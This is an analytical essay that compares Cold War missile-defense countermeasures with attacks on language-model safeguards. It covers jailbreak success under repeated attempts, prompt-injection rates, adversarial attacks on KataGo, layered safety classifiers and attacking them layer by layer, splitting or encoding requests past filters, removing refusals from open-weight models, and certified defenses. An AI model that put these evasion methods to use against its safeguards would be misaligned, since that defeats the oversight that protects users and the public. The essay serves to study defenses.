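If every request had the same chance of success on each attempt, the formula predicts that the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet would rise from 41 percent after 100 attempts to almost 100 percent after 10,000. The measured rate after 10,000 attempts was 78 percent.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found the reason in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* The formula works well for each request separately, but some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that half the requests succeed on 1 percent of attempts and the other half on one attempt in 100,000. The average success rate for one attempt is about 0.5 percent. Applying the formula to that average gives 99 percent success after 1,000 attempts. The actual figure is about 50 percent, because nearly all the easy requests will have succeeded by then but only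 about 1 percent of the hard ones.

With a whole range of difficulties, the average creeps upward as attempts are added. Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law,

−log(average success rate) ≈ *a* × *k*⁻ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model. Using the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a power law appears when the list contains enough requests with a success rate near zero. One model, Llama 3 8B, broke the pattern in a way that supports their explanation. It eventually answered every request on the list, so there were no very hard ones left to slow the average down, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

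Researchers disagree about exactly how the chance of success rises with the number of attempts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a power law for weak attacks and a much faster, exponential approach to certain success for strong ones. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the curve is never a clean power law and that the exponential part may come from using a short list of requests. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once only that one is left, the simple formula applies again. Biroli tested only small models, mostly with a kind of noise that an outside user could not add. The dispute matters mainly to a developer who wants to predict the results of a million attempts from a few hundred.

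Biroli's analysis also compares two ways of using the same number of attempts. Suppose that one in every hundred altered versions of a request works half the time, and the others never work. An attacker who tries 100 different versions once each has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39 percent, chance of success. An attacker who sends one version 100 times has a chance of about 1 percent, because that version probably never works. The second attacker's attempts are far from independent, since they all fail if the chosen version doesn't work.

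The table shows the same shortfall in prompt injection tests of newer models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6, which was tested without extra safeguards while operating a graphical interface, come from VentureBeat. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for the other two. The last column applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

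| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. In every row, the attacker gains a lot from repeated attempts, though less than the formula predicts.

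Repeated attempts do not always succeed. VentureBeat also reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, describes a test in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Opus 4.6, trying to make it leak a secret. Nobody succeeded, although Google suspended the assistant's account because of the volume of email. If each email had an independent 0.1 percent chance of success, the probability of 6,000 failures in a row would be about one in 400. But if most senders tried the same few ideas, the failures are much weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

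The formula underestimates the chances of an attacker who learns from each failure, because later attempts are better than earlier ones. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) mention this limit in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and also report a problem with the scoring. They sent 50 forbidden requests to an older model, Llama 2, 100 times each without changing a word. A program that looked for phrases of refusal counted all 50 as successful attacks, but a language model that judged whether the answers were specific and convincing counted only half. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

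The judge's mistakes accumulate with repeated attempts, just as the attacker's successes do. If a judge wrongly labels 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, then after 100 attempts at each request it will report success on about 63 percent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues avoided most of this problem by checking the flagged answers by hand.

### A Go program that loses to a weak player

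The fullest study of an attacker practicing against a fixed opponent comes from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself. It can also search through thousands of possible continuations before a move, and with enough search it plays far better than any person.

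The researchers trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could not see KataGo's parameters, but they could give its network any position and see its output, which they called gray-box access. The attacking program learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When planning a move, it used the frozen network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved, because a beginner that loses every game learns very little.

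The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo's training used. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost the next 1,000 games.

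Another attacker, trained against the repaired program, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and about 96 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is a superhuman level. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until the move before.

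Training the second attacker took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo. Ordinary amateurs could beat this attacker at Go. People had played against KataGo and studied its games since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited either weakness.

The ring attack also gives a rough idea of how much practice against the real target helps. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, and when it played two other superhuman programs, it beat Leela Zero in 6.1 percent of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5 percent. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the attacker still planned its moves as if it were facing KataGo. But an attacker without feedback can probably expect a win rate closer to these than to the one against KataGo.

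One of the researchers, a Go expert, did much better with the same idea. He studied the attacker's games until he could build the ring himself. Without help from a computer, he then won more than 90 percent of his games against a KataGo program that strangers were running on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally make the game hopeless. Other people used the method to beat several other programs.

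The attacking program had learned detailed responses to KataGo's habits, and these did not work well against other programs. The expert had learned that strong Go programs misjudge rings, a weakness many of them shared. Decoys may differ in the same way. The Soviets would need to practice against the American software to develop a decoy that exploits one of its quirks, but not to develop one that relies on sensors being unable to weigh objects in space.

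### Three attempts to repair the Go program

KataGo's developer changed the program's training so that a small share of games, 0.08 percent at first, started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after more training against the improved program, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games in which KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

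Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair after it had run for longer, along with two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against all three programs. When the programs examined 65,536 positions per move, they lost 56, 42 and 78 percent of their games respectively to the ring attack.

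Training on rings did not teach the programs to recognize every ring. The new attackers varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human player. One attacker also found a trick unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason. That attacker won 91 percent of games against a version of KataGo that had trained on ring positions and examined 512 positions per move. The attacker used 6 percent as much computing as KataGo's training.

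The repairs did increase the computing needed for an attack. After the nine rounds, a freshly trained attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move but only 4 percent at 4,096. Preparing a defender for known attacks also took relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. But new attackers kept finding variations that the defender had not trained on.

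The Go results are good evidence that excellent average performance does not protect a fixed program from an opponent who can practice against it, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Go should have been an easy case for the defense, because the rules limit the attacker to legal moves, the program plays better than any person, and self-play had given it practice against a skilled opponent.

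### Physical decoys, one war and many users

A decoy has to fit on a missile and survive the launch. Engineers need months or years to change it, so its designer has to persuade other people that an idea is good before anyone builds it. A user can change the text of a request in seconds, and so can try ideas that will probably fail. Some attacks on learned models also face physical limits. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a person who has to wear makeup or prosthetics to be mistaken for somebody else.

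A Soviet attack would have involved up to 10,000 warheads, but they would not have been independent attempts to get past the defense. If they all traveled with the same kind of decoy, the decoys would probably work for all of them or for none. Soviet planners could have reduced the risk of every decoy failing by using several designs. If five designs each had an independent 30 percent chance of fooling the defense, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. With 10,000 warheads divided equally among the designs, one working design would protect 2,000 of them, more than enough to destroy a country's cities.

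The Soviet Union could not have tried again after a failed attack, because the United States would have retaliated. Uncertainty about the outcome might therefore have deterred the Soviet Union, but it does not deter someone attacking a chatbot, who can try a jailbreak to see if it works and usually risks nothing worse than a refusal or a closed account.

American planners also knew who their opponent was, whereas a popular model has very many users, many of them anonymous. Some attacks will succeed even if no user is persistent. If a million people each make one attempt with a one-in-100,000 chance of success, about ten will succeed. Limiting each account to a few attempts therefore doesn't limit the total number of attempts. However, continuous use also gives the developer feedback, because failed attacks leave records the developer can study. SDI's engineers would have lacked such records.

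### Skilled people as attackers

The 1980s critics imagined an intelligent opponent who studied the defense and thought of something its designers had missed. But a gradient search can find an attack without anyone understanding why the attack succeeds. In research on images, simple gradient-search programs find attacks far better than people do.

Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people working by trial and error routinely do better than automated attacks against language models, the reverse of what happens with images. They consider images the unusual case, because in most of computer security people find the best attacks and use programs mainly as tools. The exceptions are simple searches, such as guessing passwords. In the competition they organized, people produced 265 successful attacks on a defense that marks trusted text and 178 on the one that repeats the user's request.

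These attackers find ideas as Soviet designers did, by noticing what a defense depends on. The designer who proposed giving one missile eight second stages had noticed that a boost-phase defense depends on each missile being a single target. Someone who presents a hidden instruction as a necessary first step toward the user's task has noticed that a defense depends on the instruction being different from the task. Either person could have had the idea before trying it on the real system.

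The advantage of human attackers may not last. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI has trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play. In August 2026, about 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests with instructions hidden in web pages, emails and files, an average of 3.77 percent of attacks succeeded. Neither figure measures how well skilled people would have done against the same model.

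The human attackers also differed from Soviet planners in that they could use trial and error. Their success rates for a single attempt are closer to the Soviet situation than those for many attempts, but even these are probably too high, since people had been able to develop such attacks by trying them on other language models. In a better test of the critics' argument, skilled people would get a full written description of a defense, several months to think, and a single attempt.

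## Whether layers, repairs or proofs can save the defense

The critics' argument applies to a defense that cannot be changed or repaired during battle. It might not hold if the defender places several different defenses one behind another, repairs the defense between attacks, or proves in advance that a certain kind of attack cannot work. SDI's supporters relied mostly on layers, while companies that run language models use both layers and repairs.

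### Three layers that each miss one in five

The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* (1984) makes the usual case for layers. A missile would face weapons in every phase of its flight, so no single layer would have to be perfect, and each would leave fewer targets for the next. The attacker would need a different countermeasure for each layer, and some countermeasures might interfere with others.

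Suppose that each of three layers misses 20 percent of the warheads that reach it, and that the misses are independent. The share that gets through all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or 0.8 percent. Out of 10,000 warheads, 80 would arrive. That would still be a catastrophe, but any one of the layers alone would let through 2,000.

If the attacker has balloons that make the midcourse layer useless, the share of warheads that get through rises to 0.2 × 1 × 0.2, or 4 percent, and 400 arrive. If a single countermeasure makes each of the three layers miss 90 percent, the share is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent, and about 7,300 arrive.

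Even a small chance of such a countermeasure matters more than the quality of the layers. If there is one chance in ten that the attacker has it, the average share getting through is

0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 72.9% ≈ 8%,

ten times the original figure. As with the relay stations, another layer with the same weakness would help very little. A fourth would lower this average only to 6.7 percent.

The Heritage Foundation was right that few countermeasures could work in every phase. A faster-burning rocket does not hide a warhead in midcourse, and decoy balloons do not survive the atmosphere. Equipment that the layers shared was more likely to be a common weakness. In the first system SDI's managers proposed, satellites would watch for launches and carry the weapons for the boost phase. The ground-based interceptors might also have depended on satellites to find their targets. The Office of Technology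 Assessment thought that nuclear weapons fired at satellites from the ground would significantly threaten every planned stage of SDI, especially the first two. SDIO officials replied that they could protect the satellites well enough.

The layers could also fail together even if an attacker targets only one, because its failure can overload the next. Suppose the midcourse layer can engage 3,000 warheads and destroys 80 percent of those it engages. If the boost layer lets 2,000 through, the midcourse layer misses 400, or 20 percent. If the boost layer fails and lets 8,000 through, the midcourse layer destroys 2,400 and misses 5,600, or 70 percent.

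### Filters around a language model

Developers put layers around language models too. The first layer is the model's own training to refuse, and separate models then check the user's request, the answer, or both. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described such a system at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained two filters on them, one to read the request and the other to read the answer as the model produced it.

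To test a prototype, the researchers invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that works on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. About 183 people actively took part. Each had to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers described the system's design to them and, for most of the program, told them which answers were detailed enough to count, so in some ways they had more help than a real attacker would. The researchers estimate that participants spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours on the attacks. None of the 113 reports they submitted had answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

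This is strong evidence about the prototype, but the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, and blocking attacks is easier for a filter that refuses this much than for one that is commercially usable. An improved version, which needed about 24 percent more computing, added only 0.38 percentage points to the unfiltered model's refusal rate. It stopped more than 95 percent of a collection of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14 percent for the unfiltered model, but the human testers had not attacked this version.

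The defense did worse in a later public challenge. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, and four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer added, using a random sample of the attacks people had tried on the prototype. The attacks succeeded about 14 percent of the time against a model protected only by its training to refuse, 2 percent with the filter on requests, and 0.5 percent with the filter on answers as well. The second filter stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had gotten past the first. But this was a static test, and an adaptive attack may succeed much more often.

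Sharma and colleagues also describe a case in which multiplying probabilities helps the defender. Making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. They offer this model only as an illustration, and it assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption, because if it works at one step it will probably work at the others.

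### What the two filters had in common

Further testing exposed a weakness in having one filter check only the request and the other only the answer. Attackers could spread the forbidden content across the conversation so that neither part looked harmful by itself, although anyone who read both would have understood. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single filter that reads the answer together with the request. They then reduced the compute required by having a lightweight filter check everything and pass only suspicious conversations to one that uses more compute.

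The table compares four systems that Anthropic paid people to attack. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Computing cost of the filters (first system = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
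| One filter that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then an expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| A probe inside the model, then a filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers attacked the last system for about 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. The fall in cost is large and easy to measure. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are so small. If the last system had been no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and testers would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance, even if every attempt had been independent. The questions and rewards also changed between tests. Experts outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

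The probe in the last system deals with correlated failure directly. It uses a simple formula to calculate a score from the model's own internal numbers as the model writes, so it needs almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the probe and two ordinary filters scored about 7,000 recorded conversations with attackers. The two filters tended to agree with each other more than the probe agreed with the filter it was paired with. Combining the probe with one filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two filters, even though the filter that the probe replaced needed far more computation.

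This is what the arithmetic of layers predicts, but the probe is still not fully independent of the other filters. SDI's layers at least used different physics, while the probe was trained on the same examples as the other filters, so all of them are likely to miss a kind of attack that the examples left out.

### Beating the layers one at a time

Layers also give less protection if the attacker can tell which one blocked an attempt. Suppose that one wording in a hundred gets past each of three filters, independently. About one wording in a million then gets past all three, so an attacker who has to beat them all at once needs about a million tries. An attacker who can work on each filter separately needs about a hundred tries for each, or 300 in all, provided the three tricks still work when combined.

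McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the research group FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), built a pipeline of filters to study this. Three existing attacks failed against its best filters on a set of requests related to catastrophic misuse. The researchers then attacked the pipeline in stages, finding a way past each part and combining the results, and succeeded on 71 percent of the requests. When they developed the attack on a similar pipeline, without practicing on the target, they succeeded on 33 percent, less than half the earlier rate. This second test is closer to the Soviet Union's situation.

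In February 2026, AISI announced a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's filters, although the attacker could see only whether the system had blocked each input. By AISI's account, people had spent more than 3,700 hours on those filters and found only one fully successful attack. The same method also beat a filter that OpenAI used with GPT-5. The human testing had been good evidence that Anthropic's filters could resist people like the ones it hired, but weaker evidence that they could resist a method nobody had yet invented.

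### Hours to find a jailbreak

AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have examined, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. This fits the claim that any fixed defense will be broken, but AISI also measures how long each jailbreak takes to find, and the times vary widely. Of the two attacks described earlier, the ten-minute one used a weakness that was already public, while the seven-hour one required the expert to invent a new attack.

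Jailbreaks take a long time only on the best-defended subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for questions about biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI found that a model's resistance to attack depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into the defense and had almost no relationship to how capable the model was.

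More recent figures don't show a clear trend. CNAS (2026), a report from a research institute in Washington, says that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. That is close to the seven hours of the earlier test, but the models and possibly the subjects were different, so the similar times don't show that defenses have stopped improving. In June, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. The US government had nonetheless just responded to an attack that the company described as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

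A defense that experts can break in seven hours may still be useful, because AISI expects a beginner to take far longer. AISI also argues that strong defenses on the most capable models can delay when dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving others time to prepare. The SDIO's first stage had a similarly modest aim.

### Repairs in a long campaign

The premise that nobody can repair the software during the battle is true of a missile attack that lasts less than an hour. It is mostly false for a language model that runs on its developer's own computers. Attacks on the model go on for years, every request passes through those computers, and the developer can change the filters at any time.

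Parnas described programming in similar terms. He called it "a trial and error craft" and wrote that companies release software when the rate of discovering new errors "slows down to one that management considers acceptable." Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of this sort, the number of serious weaknesses found per thousand attempts. Parnas objected that SDI's software would have to be reliable when first used, a requirement that doesn't apply to a chatbot's filters.

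A developer can also watch for repeated attempts, because a search for a jailbreak usually produces many blocked requests before it succeeds. The researchers who developed the automated attack on Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters used accounts that were exempt from bans. OpenAI would probably have closed an ordinary account after so many blocked requests. An attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts, but that takes money and effort.

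In *Rapid Response* (2024), Alwin Peng, Julian Michael and colleagues studied how a developer could quickly block a new kind of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it. In their method, a language model writes many variations on each example, and the developer uses them to train a filter. With one example of each kind of attack, the best version reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15.

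The difference between 240 and 15 matters because attackers will respond to the repair. After KataGo's developer repaired the Go program against a known attack, researchers kept finding new variations. They could practice on a frozen program for as long as they liked, while someone attacking a hosted model has to keep searching as the developer watches and changes it. Repair works if the developer can find and fix attacks faster than attackers can replace them, but nobody has published good measurements of both speeds for the same model.

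Repair also comes too late to stop the first successful attacks. If 200 people a day use a new jailbreak and the developer takes three days to notice and block it, about 600 people will have used it. A company might accept this if the jailbreak reveals the ending of a detective novel, or even if it produces most kinds of insults and scams. But a single answer that helps somebody make a weapon may do irreversible harm, because the developer cannot take it back. The same is true of an assistant that leaks a password or deletes the only copy of a file. In these cases the battle ends with the first successful attack, so the fifth premise holds again.

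It also holds when a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights. Anyone can then run a copy on their own computer, where the developer cannot see the attacks or change the model. AISI reports that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any filters around it. Davies estimates that models with published weights are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A developer can release a safer version, but people who want the old one will keep it.

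Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that attackers have less to extract from the model. AISI tested this on published protein models and found that it worked but might not last if someone trained the model further. An attacker who has the weights and the missing data can try to train the omitted material back in.

### What a proof would have to prove

If engineers could prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input, they would not need to guess which attacks are coming, because no input an opponent chose could make the program violate the specification.

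Parnas had several reasons for thinking that proving programs correct would not help SDI. The programs whose proofs he had seen were well under 500 lines and did neat mathematical tasks. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would get the right answer after part of its hardware failed, and that proof made extremely unrealistic assumptions. SDI's software would have to work while the enemy was destroying its equipment. His most basic objection was again that SDI had no trustworthy specification, and he wrote of a proof without one, "I do not know what such a proof would mean if I had it."

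Machine learning researchers have since found ways to obtain one narrow kind of guarantee for large neural networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the best-known method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all, and gives the most common answer.

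An attacker who changes the original picture slightly also shifts all the noisy copies slightly. If the shift is small compared with the noise, most of the copies could have come from either picture, so the vote can't change much. Let *p* be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, *σ* the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ the share of a bell curve below a given point, as in Kintner's formulas. After a change *δ*, the winning label's share is at least

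Φ( Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖ / *σ* ),

where ‖*δ*‖ is the total length of the change. The label keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means for every change shorter than

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*).

*R* is the certified radius. If *σ* is 0.25 and 99 percent of the noisy copies get the label "cat", *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. No change shorter than that can alter the answer, whatever the attacker's method or knowledge of the network. The proof works for a classifier of any size because it depends only on the noise and the vote. In practice the program must estimate *p* from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, for 99.9 percent confidence in each guarantee.

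### The cost of the guarantee

More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognize. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column shows how many pictures the program labeled correctly with a guarantee that no change up to the stated length would alter the label.

| Noise *σ* | Ordinary pictures labeled correctly | Length of change | Correct with a guarantee |
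|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The same type of network normally gets about 76 percent of ordinary pictures right, so even the smallest guarantee in the table involves some loss of accuracy. Later work reduced this loss. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues first used a separate model to remove noise from the noisy copies. They could guarantee correct labels for 71 percent of ImageNet pictures against changes of length 0.5.

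But a length of 0.5 is tiny. An attacker who spreads it evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a small color photograph can change each by only about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. Changing every number by 8/255, a common limit in research on attacks, gives a length of about 12. The guarantee also does not cover cropping the picture or drawing a line across it.

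*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), by Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues, proves a similar result for text. It covers attacks that add up to 20 tokens to the end of a forbidden request. The defense runs a filter on the whole text, then deletes the last token and checks again, repeating this until it has deleted 20. One of the versions it checks must be the original request, so if the filter would catch that request alone, the defense will catch it whatever the attacker added. The method caught more than 90 percent of the harmful requests with this guarantee, but it needs many extra checks, each of which could mistakenly flag an innocent request. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who reword the request instead of adding to it.

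These proofs make real progress on the part of Parnas's objection that concerned size, but less on the part about specifications. Cohen and colleagues' proof uses the specification that the label should not change when the picture changes by less than *R*. That is reasonable, but much weaker than requiring the label to be correct. A program that confidently calls a cat a toaster can have a large certified radius. Nobody has written a mathematical definition of "looks like a cat" or "helps someone make a weapon" for a proof to use.

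A missile defender could use the same method to prove that no small change in an object's measured brightness would alter its classification. Such a proof would probably help against sensor noise, but it would not help much against a Soviet designer, who could give the object almost any brightness.

### Proofs that no filter can work

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), David Glukhov, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues have tried to prove the opposite, that no filter can be reliable. Their first argument comes from the theory of computation. A language model can write programs, and no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will do something forbidden. So a filter that must judge all possible outputs by what they mean or do cannot always be right.

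This argument requires the filter to be correct for every program, including infinitely many that nobody would write. A real filter can refuse any program it cannot analyze, as long as people tolerate the wrongful refusals.

Their other arguments are closer to practice. If a model can encode its answer so that the user can decode it but the filter can't, the filter has to block everything it can't interpret or risk letting the answer through. A user may also be able to assemble a forbidden answer from permitted ones. A customer of the bookshop could ask which characters appear in the sequel and work out the murderer from who is missing. No single answer gives away the ending, so a filter that checks each one separately will allow them all.

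In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Sarah Ball, Greg Gluch and colleagues prove that for some models no efficient filter can separate harmful requests from harmless ones, provided that certain puzzles from cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe. Companies want filters that use less computing than the model they protect. In their argument, an attacker hides a forbidden request inside a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve but the filter does not. To the filter, it looks just like a harmless puzzle. They also describe a setting in which the same difficulty affects filters that check the model's answers.

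The proof shows that such models can exist, but not that today's models can reliably solve these puzzles while answering a question. It also does not establish how often a filter will fail against the attacks people actually use, and it does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model. A developer could refuse all puzzles of this kind, but that would also block some honest users.

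Disguises can also make the answers an attacker gets less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that break up a request and disguise the answer, using a difficult set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other. An attacker using either one would get past some filters but receive many more wrong answers, much as a missile that carries heavier decoys has to carry fewer warheads. Some disguises reduce accuracy less than others, though, and attackers will look for those.

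Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that the judgment has to be part of the model itself. Their proof supports this for the worst case. The probe in Anthropic's latest system is a small step in that direction, because it reads the model's internal numbers after the model has processed the request. The proof does not settle whether the probe would detect a request that the model had just decoded, but researchers could test this.
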